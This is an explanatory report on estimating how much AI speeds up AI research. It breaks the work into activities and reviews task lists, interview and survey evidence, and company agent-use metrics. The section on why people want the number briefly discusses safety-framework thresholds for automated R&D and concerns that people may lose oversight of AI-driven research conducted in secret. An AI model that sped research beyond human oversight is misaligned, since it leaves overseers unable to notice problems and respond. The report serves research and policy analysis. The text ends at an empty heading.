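# Breaking AI research into activities and estimating how much of it can be automated

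## What the estimate is for and how AI research is done

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, building, training, testing and improving AI models, including the engineering involved. AI companies now use their own models for much of this work, and both the companies and outside researchers want to know how much this can speed it up. One way to find out is to break the work into activities, such as writing code or choosing what to test, and estimate how much of researchers' time each takes. The estimator then judges how much of each activity AI can do and combines the answers into a single estimate of the speedup.

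The estimate is an attempt to explain why research is not many times faster if AI can write most of a laboratory's code. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that autumn that Anthropic was developing its AI systems only around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The eightfold and twofold increases are measured from different years, so they are not exactly comparable, but the gap between them is wide.

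Some of the gap comes from counting lines of code, which Anthropic itself calls an imperfect measure that almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a perfect measure of code would leave a gap, because coding is only part of the work. Writing code faster does not by itself shorten the time researchers spend deciding what is worth testing, waiting for machines, making sense of odd results and talking to each other. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computer science that the part of a job left unimproved limits how much faster the whole job can become.

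### One project from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary project, a researcher at an AI company thinks the company's language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would be better at mathematics if they learned from more worked solutions.

Before she had that thought, she had to choose a problem. The models have plenty of weaknesses, and she had to guess which ones matter and which ones she could do something about. A researcher interviewed by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, also described first spending time working out what the important problem is and where there is room for progress, then thinking about what to do, and then doing the "raw execution work". Somebody also has to decide whether the project deserves a share of the company's computing power, or compute, which is always in demand.

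Next she needs an idea precise enough to test. She reads what others have tried, inside and outside the company, and guesses that replacing 5% of the ordinary web text in the training data with worked solutions will raise the model's mathematics scores without changing its other abilities. Many ideas in AI research have nothing to do with raising scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes questions about how a system might behave on a new test, or what causes a behaviour researchers have already seen.

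A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust little by little during a training run as the model works through a body of data. The run that produces a company's main model costs too much to repeat for every idea, so the researcher plans an experiment, a smaller test that isolates the one thing she wants to know. She will train two small models that differ only in that twentieth of their data. She has to decide how small they can be before the results stop carrying over to large models, how many times to repeat the comparison, and how big a difference would convince her. She also needs an evaluation, which is a set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. If none covers the kind of mathematics she cares about, she has to build one.

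Next, she writes the code. She has to collect or generate the worked solutions, clean them and mix them into the data, change the training program, and set up the evaluation to run by itself. Some of this will be wrong the first time. With the worse bugs, the program still runs to the end and produces a believable but false number.

Here she can hand much of the work to an agent, an AI model that carries out a multi-step task with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. She describes what she wants, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests, fixes its own mistakes and returns a finished change. She or a colleague may still want to read it before merging it. Anthropic reports that as it began pushing more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

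With the code ready, she launches the run on a computing cluster, a large number of specialised chips connected to share one job. Sometimes this only means starting a program, but Chan and colleagues explain that a large experiment is harder because researchers have to spread it efficiently over many machines and monitor it for signs of failure, which for a big training run takes rules of thumb and improvised interventions. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), a proposed catalogue of the tasks in AI research, lists this monitoring separately from maintaining the cluster itself, which aims to keep the machines working, in use and quick to recover from faults.

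Faults on a cluster can take days to fix. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally have expected two to three days of work. Such help shortens the interruptions to a run but not the run itself. An experiment that needs a week on the available chips still needs a week, even if an agent wrote the code in ten minutes.

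Suppose the model that learned from worked solutions scores three points higher. The researcher has to work out whether to trust the result. The difference could be due to chance. Some of the test questions might have been in the new training data, in which case the model had already seen the answers. Or the model might have improved at mathematics but got worse at following instructions, which nobody measured. Each possibility can lead to another experiment, so the project goes back to the design stage, perhaps several times.

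Once she trusts the result, she reports it by making charts, writing a summary, and answering colleagues who think she has missed something. The last step is deciding whether to scale the idea up, and she usually doesn't decide alone. Scaling up means trying the change on larger models and, if it still works, putting it into the core training run for the company's next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same path, from designing an improvement to integrating it into a core run, and adds that a failure at any step can constrain the entire loop. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up.

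Anthropic divides this work into two broad kinds. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) draw much the same line between the tasks of research engineers and those of research scientists, though they note that the two jobs overlap in practice. Scientists' work depends heavily on research judgement, often called research taste, which is skill at choosing the problems, ideas and experiments worth pursuing. Anthropic considers people better than AI at this for now.

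What counts as AI R&D is partly a matter of choice. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better chips when it contributes to better AI. Chan and colleagues explicitly include research on safety and security. Breakdowns of research work normally leave out other things a company has to do, such as raising money, hiring people and running offices. Two estimates can therefore differ because one covers more activities than the other.

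### From a list of activities to one number

The estimate turns projects like this into a number in four steps:

1. List the activities that make up the work.
2. Weigh each activity by its time share, the fraction of researchers' working hours that it takes.
3. Judge how far AI can do each activity. The answer may be a rating, or an activity speedup: how many times less human time the activity takes with AI than without it.
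4. Combine the answers into an overall speedup, which is how many times faster the whole body of research work gets done.

Epoch AI acknowledges that even with a complete list of tasks, researchers would still have to measure how well AI performs each one.

AI changes the share of time researchers spend on each activity. If coding took twenty hours of a researcher's week and agents have cut it to four, a survey of her current hours will record coding as a minor activity, and an estimate built on that survey will miss most of the time AI has already saved her. So a time share means little without a note of whether it was measured before or after AI help.

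Combining the answers is difficult for a different reason, since it requires judging how well more of one activity can make up for too little of another. If experiments are easy to run, a team can partly make up for choosing them poorly by testing ten mediocre ideas instead of thinking hard about one. But no amount of extra code makes up for a result that nobody has understood. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes an economist's approach to research fields from cancer treatment to software design and identifies similar factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

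Public discussion of the results often conflates three quantities that can differ widely: the share of tasks AI does, the overall speedup (how much faster the work gets done), and the speedup of AI progress (how much faster the models improve).

Suppose AI completely takes over nine of a laboratory's ten activities, and the tenth takes up half of everyone's week. AI then does 90% of the activities, but the work can go at most twice as fast, because the tenth still takes half a week. The models may well improve at less than twice the old pace, since a team that prepares its experiments in half the time may just wait longer for the same chips. Progress may also speed up without any help from AI if the company doubles its cluster. In OpenAI's own records, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 as researchers used agents more, but the company's compute had also grown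 significantly, so we can't tell from the count alone how much of the rise came from the agents.

These distinctions can explain an apparent disagreement. Kwa (2026), writing for METR but giving his own opinion, estimated a considerably larger speedup at Anthropic than the company had reported. He thought the most likely reason was that the two were estimating different things. His figure was for how much more a researcher gets done, while Anthropic's was for the pace of its R&D as a whole, which depends on compute as well as people. OpenAI's later report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), separates such measures, classifying researchers' use of time as an input and code, experiments and model progress as outputs.

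### Why people want the number

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the modern version of the argument, AI that can do AI research produces better AI, which does the research better still. Forecasters who take this seriously want to estimate how close AI is to doing the research, but the usual evidence is indirect. Epoch AI complains that forecasters extend trends in whatever is easy to measure, such as the compute that goes into models or the length of the tasks that models can complete. With a list of research activities, a forecaster can at least see which parts of the job a rising test score covers.

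It is doubtful that this would settle much. Toner and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off well before that. Much of the dispute is about the activities that AI cannot yet do. One camp expects these to be automated next, and thinks that automating the earlier ones will speed this up. The other suspects that AI has so far automated tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check, so quick success there only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. People may also keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not decide between the camps, since each can explain why progress will later return to the path it expects. An estimate of today's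 speedup has the same limitation, because a modest figure is compatible with either outcome.

Companies have a more immediate use for the number. Several have published safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when their models show signs of becoming more dangerous, and the automation of AI R&D is one of those signs. Anthropic's test in April 2026 was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its AI progress, and it judged itself "well short" of that, in a passage that Kwa quotes. Because the test concerns the progress of the models, counting code or automated tasks cannot show whether it has been met. Kwa also worries that it may be met too late to serve as a warning. If progress depends heavily on compute, researchers' own work would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two before progress doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated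 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For governments and the public, the concern is partly about control. Toner and colleagues worry that as AI takes on more of the research, people will understand and oversee less of it, and that faster progress will leave them less time to notice problems and respond. They also think research could accelerate enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. Chan and colleagues point to decisions that depend on the facts, such as what companies should have to report and whether the law should require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D.

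Those facts come almost entirely from the companies. Toner and colleagues describe the supply of information as patchy and voluntary, though it has improved somewhat since their workshop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public follow how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies allocate their compute. It gives a snapshot of each from inside Anthropic. OpenAI has argued that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

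Outside checking also has limits, even when a company cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data and let METR freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

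## Lists of the activities that make up AI research

Economists who study automation usually look at tasks rather than whole jobs, because a new technology tends to take over only some of what a worker does. To do this for a whole economy, they need a list of the tasks in each occupation. The standard list in the United States is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 occupations.

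Researchers who study how AI will affect work rely heavily on O*NET. _Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_ (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 such studies and found that 16 used O*NET data. A common method is to rate how far AI can do each task or help with it, then average the ratings into a score for the occupation. In a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, for example, a task counted as exposed to AI if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, and an occupation's core tasks counted double. Estimating the speedup of AI research works in much the same way, but involves breaking down one kind of work instead of hundreds.

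The database has very little on AI research. The closest entry is O*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, where the site's *Occupation keyword search* lists the job title "Machine Learning Research Scientist". The entry has fifteen tasks. About half are management tasks, such as scheduling work, approving budgets and directing the daily operations of departments, and another is maintaining network hardware. The tasks include training subordinates, but not training models or running experiments, and none contains the word "research".

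The technical tasks are too broad to rate sensibly. One of them reads "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." As Epoch AI points out, almost everything an AI engineer does involves computer software. The description covers both fixing a known bug and working out why a new training method fails on large models. AI might fix the bug on its own but be little help with the training method, so a single rating for the task would describe neither. The entry doesn't break the task down further. That is reasonable for a database that has to cover the whole economy, but it makes the entry useless for tracking the automation of AI research.

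Other occupations have the same problem to some degree. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) observe that each task in the database combines several elements, so it is often hard to tell which one matters in a given case. They split 20,950 tasks into 15,989 "atomic activities", each a verb and an object, such as "select method". There are fewer activities than tasks because the same activity can appear in many tasks.

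### Epoch AI's list

In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a similar database for AI research alone. It lists more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. They compiled it from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and they describe it as a first attempt that they want others to correct. They published it in Epoch AI's newsletter, where articles give their writers' opinions and not necessarily the organisation's.

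Envisioning's glossary entry _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists six categories for the tasks: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The categories follow the course of a project. In the invented mathematics project, the researcher decided which weakness to work on, designed a comparison of two small models, built the training code, ran the two models on the cluster, analysed whether the three extra points were due to chance, and communicated her results through charts and answers to sceptical colleagues.

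Each category has its own inputs and outputs, which helps settle where one ends and the next begins. For example, the input to Run might be a finished benchmark (a standard test for models) and the software needed to administer it, and the output would be the final results. Making the benchmark therefore comes before Run, and interpreting the results comes after it.

The categories divide into subcategories. Run has three:

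- Monitoring runs: watching training and evaluation runs while they are in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course.
- Hardware infrastructure operations: looking after the clusters themselves.
- Inference reliability engineering: keeping the service that answers customers' requests stable and fast, and restoring it when it fails.

The list of research tasks surprisingly includes customer service. A company that automated all of its reliability engineering would also score higher on the list, but its experiments would finish sooner only to the extent that the engineers moved to research. Anyone estimating how much automation would speed up research may have to leave such tasks out.

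The subcategories are divided into individual tasks. Those under monitoring are as specific as watching a run and catching a potential problem when it arises. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an earlier Epoch AI report based on interviews with eight researchers, divides the same work into checking logs (a program's running record of what it is doing) to follow a run's progress, detecting faults in the cluster, and resolving errors. People can rate tasks of this size because they can imagine giving one to an agent and seeing whether it succeeds.

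Dividing research into activities has no natural stopping point. Resolving an error could be split into finding the cause, choosing a fix and restarting the run, and each of those could be split again. Denain, Kwon and Ho's practical rule was to split a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. An agent that can read logs all night may still be bad at deciding whether to abandon a run that has already used a week of computing, so it makes sense to list these two tasks separately. If AI would probably learn to do both in the same month, one entry is enough.

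They also divided the work more finely where it requires research judgement, because people seem to disagree about such tasks. Their example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the later part of training that shapes how a model behaves.

Denain, Kwon and Ho decided against organising their list by the stages of a model's life: pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data, then post-training, and then inference, when the finished model is in use. Some tasks do not belong to any one stage, partly because real training is much messier than this three-stage picture. Others belong to several stages and would have to be listed more than once. Researchers write code for experiments at every stage, for instance, and listing coding three times would give it three times the influence on any count of automated tasks.

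### Earlier lists

Microsoft researchers had organised work by stages some years earlier. For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 people at the company, mostly in senior roles, and then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of its internal AI mailing lists, 551 of whom responded. Most respondents were building AI into products such as search engines and voice assistants, and only 7% had research jobs, so the study describes a different kind of work from research at a leading AI company today.

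Amershi and colleagues describe a workflow with nine stages. A team decides what the model is for, then collects data, cleans it and labels it. Labelling means attaching the right answer to each example, such as the names of the objects in a photograph. The team then chooses which attributes of the data the model will use (feature engineering), trains the model, evaluates it, deploys it in a product and monitors it there. Amershi and colleagues stress that the process isn't linear. The team may return to any earlier stage after a bad evaluation or if a problem turns up after release.

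Microsoft Research's questionnaire, *Software Engineering and AI*, covered how many hours a week people spent on each of the nine activities. It separately covered five more that cut across all of them: management, documentation, debugging, learning (which included reading research papers) and scheduled meetings. An estimate based only on the nine stages would leave out the time spent on these five.

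Owen's list is closer to research. It expands on Huang and colleagues' description of experimentation as a cycle of designing experiments, running them, analysing the results and trying again. His loop has four parts: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Communication and studying other people's work are outside the loop.

Smaller research loops can start inside the main one. A researcher who is coding a test of a new model design may get a result that makes no sense, guess at the cause and run a small experiment to check that guess, all before the original experiment has begun. This work could reasonably be classified as debugging, creating hypotheses or analysis.

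The table shows where six common activities fall in each list.

| Activity | Nine stages (Amershi and colleagues, with Microsoft Research's extra questions) | Research loop (Owen) | Six categories (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Model requirements | Creating hypotheses | Decide and Design |
| Coding | No stage of its own; debugging is one of the extra questions | Designing experiments | Build |
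| Running and monitoring | Model training | Running experiments | Run |
| Analysis | Model evaluation | Analysing results | Analyze |
| Reading | Extra question on learning | Outside the loop | No category of its own |
| Coordination | Extra questions on management and meetings | Outside the loop, as communication | Communicate |

An activity's name can be a poor guide to the work it covers. "Designing experiments" in Owen's loop is mostly engineering: writing a first working version, making existing code more efficient, and debugging. Owen puts planning the experiment under creating hypotheses. "Monitoring" at Microsoft meant tracking a model after its release, including what customers thought of it, whereas Owen and Epoch AI use the word for watching a run in progress. Multiplying the hours for monitoring from one list by the automation rating from another would therefore combine figures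 for two different jobs.

None of the three lists has a clear place for reading, and only one includes coordination in its main structure. Both take up working hours, so a list that omits them makes the other activities look like a larger share of the job than they are. If AI is better at those activities than at reading and coordination, the estimated speedup will be too high.

### How the choice of list changes the answer

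The simplest figure to calculate from a list is the share of its tasks that AI does. But whoever writes the list can greatly change this figure without meaning to.

Splitting a task into smaller ones can change the estimated share of work that is automated, even when neither the AI nor the work has changed. Suppose AI does five of the ten tasks on a list, so the work is counted as 50% automated. Monitoring a training run is one of the other five because AI can't do all of it. Someone then replaces that entry with Owen's three examples: checking logs, detecting faults in the cluster and resolving errors. AI can already do the first two, so it now does seven of twelve tasks, and the estimate rises to 58%.

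Splitting a task can also lower the share. If the list-maker had kept monitoring as one task and instead split a task that AI cannot do at all, such as choosing a research direction, into three that it also cannot do, the share would have fallen to five out of twelve, or 42%.

Weighting tasks by time removes most of this problem. Suppose each of the ten original tasks takes four hours of a forty-hour week, so that AI covers 20 hours. Splitting the choice of research direction into three tasks still leaves it at four hours in total, so the automated share stays at 50%. If monitoring is split up, and checking logs and detecting faults take an hour each, AI covers 22 of the 40 hours, or 55%. The new figure is more accurate, because the coarser list counted those two hours as work that AI couldn't do.

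The longer the list of activities, the harder it is to find out how many hours researchers spend on each. Microsoft's questionnaire asked for weekly hours on 14 activities, and asked more detailed questions only about the two that took up most of a person's time. Few researchers could say how their week divides among sixty tasks. An estimator may therefore have to choose between a long list with no reliable hours and a short one whose entries mix easy work with hard work.

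A coarse entry in a list of activities can hide large differences between the activities inside it. Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications by the activity each one mainly helps with. One branch of their catalogue, a miscellaneous group of activities that create information, such as creating budgets and creating content, accounted for 18% of the applications. But 123 of the branch's 222 atomic activities had no applications, which someone would miss if they treated the branch as a single activity and concluded that AI is very useful for it.

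Epoch AI's splitting rule is a sensible response, since it separates the parts of a task that AI can do from the parts it can't. However, it requires a forecast of when AI will learn to do each part, which is close to what the list is supposed to help forecasters work out. If AI is weakest at research judgement, the extra entries for it also lower the percentage of tasks automated, much as dividing the choice of research direction did in the example. Someone who doubted that judgement was special and gave it one entry would get a higher percentage from the same facts.

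All of this assumes that the tasks on the list are the right ones. Some of them exist only because people do the research. Denain, Kwon and Ho give the example of writing a memo that summarises the key takeaways. AI systems may have other ways of sharing what they find. If so, the memo could become unnecessary, and research could speed up even if AI were rated poorly at writing one. But for now, people direct the research and need the results explained to them.

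AI also adds work that older lists leave out. All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability said that someone has to inspect the work of an unreliable AI, and that this could cancel out the benefit if it takes long enough. Suppose an agent saves a researcher ten hours of coding a week, but she spends three hours checking its code. She gains seven hours, but an estimate based on a list that omits checking would put the gain at ten. If agents eventually did everything on the old list, research would appear fully automated even though she still had to check their code.

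Even a complete list treats tasks as separable, and some may not be. Putka and colleagues warn that performance in a job may not be a simple "sum of its parts", because the tasks depend on one another, and they think studies of AI and work have paid too little attention to this. One of Owen's interviewees thought that when nobody has done a thing before, good research includes writing the code yourself and seeing every decision you have to make, because you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. If so, handing the coding to an agent could save hours under Build but lose some of them under Analyze, and rating each task separately would not show that loss.

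The deepest problem with these lists is that AI may make progress in ways that do not look like human research. Denain, Kwon and Ho admit that a list based on how people work now would then "completely miss the action". Feature engineering is a small precedent. It was one of Microsoft's nine stages, but Amershi and colleagues noted that with some neural networks it was already blending into training, because the model learned for itself which attributes of the data to use. People could spend less time on feature engineering without anyone having built an AI that was good at it. Research could change in the same way on a larger scale, for instance if systems searched through huge numbers of model designs without forming anything a person would call a hypothesis. AI could then have a low rating for creating hypotheses while research advanced quickly without them.

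## What interviews and surveys show about researchers' time

Estimating the speedup requires knowing what share of researchers' time each activity takes, and such figures are scarce. The evidence ranges from hour-long conversations with eight people in 2024 to OpenAI's records of the work its researchers gave to agents in 2026. The conversations describe people's work in detail but include very few numbers. OpenAI's records contain plenty of data, but much of it covers what the agents did, which is a poor guide to how people spent their day.

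### Quick ideas and slow engineering

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. The UK AI Safety Institute paid for the interviews. Owen invited people who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked at large industry laboratories or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, one was at a start-up, and two were graduate students. Only four had helped develop large language models at a leading company or open-source project.

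Owen asked participants open questions about their daily work instead of having them fill in hours for a list of activities. He then looked for recurring themes and noted which participants had raised each one, going back over the interviews as new themes emerged. (Social scientists call this "coding" the answers, which is unrelated to programming.) Open questions are good for finding out what the work consists of, because people can bring up things the interviewer hadn't thought of. They are much weaker for measuring hours. If only six of the eight participants mention an activity, the other two may do it too without having brought it up.

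Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of planning and choosing ideas. One said that the rest of a project follows from the choice of topic, so a dull topic leads to a dull project. Yet their descriptions suggested that this work was quick, at least when they set time aside for it. Owen adds that it is unclear how to measure planning, because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work. For example, a researcher who thinks of her next project while fixing a bug would probably remember the afternoon as debugging.

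All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that most jobs in AI combine research and engineering, whatever their title, and that people who don't do the engineering themselves almost always manage those who do.

It is less clear how far this applies to senior staff. Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), a short summary of the same study, describes engineering as a core part of everyone's work, even as they take on more planning and management. The full report says more carefully that engineering was a core part of the work in most cases, but that more senior participants described spending less time on it as they moved into managing others. Both can be true if a senior researcher's week still revolves around engineering that other people do. But estimates of automation need to count the hours senior researchers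 spend on engineering themselves, which decline as they move into management.

The time spent running experiments varied even more between people. Only two participants separated organising runs from monitoring them, and for both, organising was substantial work. One described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs and consulting the documentation for the scheduler, the program that shares out a cluster's machines. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task.

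Seven participants mentioned studying other people's work, typically by reviewing the literature early in a project. Six mentioned communication, by which they mostly meant informal discussion with collaborators, and they often treated papers and documentation as an afterthought. One participant noted that creating and selecting training data takes a lot of research effort, although neither of the example tasks Owen showed participants covered it.

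The interviews give a rough ranking of activities by time, with engineering and debugging well above planning, but no percentages. They also describe work from before agents did much of it. The AI tools in wide use then were assistants such as Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Any time share estimated from the interviews is therefore close to what it would have been without AI help.

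### Three individual estimates

The few numbers came up when Owen asked how people's work would change if an agent could do certain tasks on its own. His example of a well-defined experiment was changing an existing language model's attention mechanism, which relates each word in a text to the others. The agent would replace it with a "sparse" version that skips many of the comparisons to save computing, then train the model a little further and measure its performance. His example for debugging was an error in the timing of operations that run side by side on a chip.

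One participant said that an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. This person had spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention, work that closely matched Owen's example. Another participant thought such an agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". A three-month project has about sixty working days, so saving two days would be roughly 3%. Five of the eight participants leaned towards the high estimate and three towards the low one.

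Differences in how people spend their week can't fully explain a gap between 3% and 60%. The sceptics mostly doubted that the example resembled the hard part of their work, which they described as more open-ended. The figure therefore depends on how much of their implementation work participants counted as well-defined, which they had to decide for themselves.

A third participant estimated that debugging took about 70% of their coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work as debugging. That definition is broad enough to include rethinking a method because the first version performed badly, which someone else might call research. The estimate is also a share of coding time only, so if coding took half of this person's week, debugging would take 35% of it. Others thought an agent that could debug would help them a great deal but were reluctant to say how much time they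 spent debugging.

Combining the 60% and the 70% would be a mistake because they come from different people and are shares of different totals. They also partly cover the same hours, since anyone implementing an experiment has to debug it. Owen calls the estimates approximate and speculative. One participant also warned that the effect of automation could be much larger or smaller than one would expect from the working hours, because it could vary greatly between research tasks.

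### What the researchers expected AI to automate

All eight participants expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about how far automation would go, and most stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

Two researchers were extremely optimistic, expecting that within five years agents would write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's description in ordinary language. Based on how they described their time, this could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants that would help but fully automate few tasks. The remaining two expected only a modest effect on research. One of them thought an AI "co-pilot" could add at most a 20 to 50% improvement, and considered even that optimistic. This person also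 thought AI could speed up research suddenly if it began to replace researchers' labour instead of assisting with it.

Owen collected five limitations that participants thought AI would have to overcome:

- Reliability (four participants). If an agent reports that a new model design failed, the researcher can't tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake.
- Open-ended planning (four), such as working out how to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% with no further instructions.
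- Long-context reasoning (three), which means making real use of a large body of code and not just being able to take it in.
- Deep reasoning (two), such as finding a way to organise a program that suits both the researcher's aims and the hardware.
- Novelty (two), because research involves things that nobody has done before and that training data can't contain.

Four people raised reliability as a limitation, and two of them expected it to improve substantially within five years. The numbers were the same for open-ended planning. Nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty expected substantial improvement in that time. Those two limitations, along with open-ended planning, matter most for creating hypotheses and analysing results, so it makes sense that participants expected people to keep doing this work for longer. Three participants also said that even a capable agent needs computing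 power, and that a laboratory might prefer to use any spare compute for experiments and larger models.

Two years later, the optimists' prediction about implementation looks the most accurate. By September 2026, OpenAI believed it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judged the results, much as the participants had expected.

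This does not settle the disagreement about time, however. The two pessimists doubted AI's abilities, but they also predicted that an agent able to do Owen's two example tasks might not speed up research much. An agent that now does those tasks well is therefore compatible with their view, unless measurements of researchers' time show that the tasks used to take up a large part of it.

### Larger surveys of other people

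Larger surveys exist, but most of their respondents do different work or answered different questions. The 2019 Microsoft questionnaire behind the nine-stage workflow surveyed almost seventy times as many people as Owen interviewed, and it asked directly for weekly hours, which he did not. But most of its respondents were adding AI to products.

A product team and a research team at a leading AI company can use the same words for different work. For a team improving a voice assistant, "data" may mean cleaning and labeling customer recordings, while for a researcher working on a large language model it may mean deciding what proportion of the training text should be mathematics. The product team may be able to train its model on a few machines, but the researcher may depend on a cluster that needs its own staff. The questionnaire also predates today's coding assistants. It is therefore useful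 as a record of how people built AI products without AI help, but its hours are a poor guide to how researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic spend their time.

Surveys of AI researchers have tended to ask when AI will be able to do their work, not how they spend their time. Owen cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of the researchers gave at least a 50% chance that all of an AI researcher's tasks could be automated by 2044. Individual predictions ranged from years to centuries, and the answers changed with the wording of the question. Even a reliable date for full automation would not show how much of the week researchers spend coding today.

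### What OpenAI has measured

A company that employs researchers is best placed to report how they spend their hours. OpenAI's November 2026 report includes a passage titled "Where researchers allocate their time", alongside measurements of how much researchers use agents and what this costs relative to human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news summary of the report, covers agent use but omits the shares of time. These can't be inferred from the figures it gives, so the table at the end of this section has no percentages from OpenAI.

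In October 2026, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The average had grown elevenfold. For over two thirds of researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged four or more. But an agent's running time doesn't measure how much of a researcher's time it used. An agent that worked all afternoon might have taken a person two minutes to start, or an hour to supervise.

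OpenAI's September report sorts the tokens (words or pieces of words that a model processes) from its coding agents into Epoch AI's six categories of activity, so it doesn't measure how researchers spend their time. In January 2026, the agents' main use was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

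The small share of tokens for planning is not good evidence that planning takes people little time, though it seems to match what Owen's participants said. Tokens measure the amount of text, and an agent can write thousands of lines of code in the time a person takes to make one decision. The breakdown also covers only work that people gave to agents, so any hours researchers spent planning without AI would not appear in it.

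Some indirect evidence suggests that people at OpenAI spend less time answering colleagues' technical questions. Several teams there have held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. These teams have noticed fewer people coming in 2026, and one has stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. The researchers who used to ask may have saved time too, or they may spend just as long working through the problem with an agent.

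In its September report, OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An average over all of them describes the organisation and may not fit any one job in it.

### Recall, diaries, calendars and logs

Different ways of measuring how someone spends their time can give different answers for the same day. Suppose the researcher with the mathematics project has an eight-hour Tuesday. She spends two hours fixing a bug, an hour in a meeting, an hour reading and thinking about what to test next, and an hour interpreting the previous day's results. An experiment runs for the other three hours. She checks on it now and then, for half an hour in total, and in between she spends an hour reviewing an agent's code, an hour making charts and half an hour answering messages.

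With recall, she answers interview or questionnaire questions some weeks later about how she usually divides her time. This is inexpensive, and it can cover activities that leave no trace, such as thinking. But she has to reconstruct the answer from memory, and she probably remembers the bug better than the messages. Owen's interviews and Microsoft's questionnaire both depend on recall.

A researcher who keeps a diary writes down what she is doing during the day, perhaps whenever a timer goes off. She has to remember less, but the interruptions are annoying and busy people may stop filling it in. A diary can also overstate the time spent on an activity if she has to choose one for each hour. She may put down "running an experiment" for three hours, or 38% of an eight-hour day, when she spent only half an hour on it, or 6%.

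Her calendar takes no extra effort, but it shows one hour of meetings and leaves the other seven hours blank, so it can't distinguish coding from reading. It is useful for measuring scheduled coordination, as long as the meetings happened and lasted as long as planned.

Activity logs come from the software a researcher uses, such as her code editor, the cluster and the program that runs her agents. Their times are exact, but they may not measure how long she worked. The cluster's log might show a three-hour experiment, and the agent's log might show five hours of work that took her one hour to review. Neither would show an hour she spent reading and thinking.

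Owen suggests screen recording to get firmer numbers than his interviews could. A recording would show her switching from the experiment to the charts, which would correct the diary's biggest mistake. It would still be hard to tell whether she was studying a chart or staring at it while planning the next experiment. It may be most informative to use the logs to find out when she switched tasks, then ask her about the unclear parts the same evening.

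### Errors that affect the speedup

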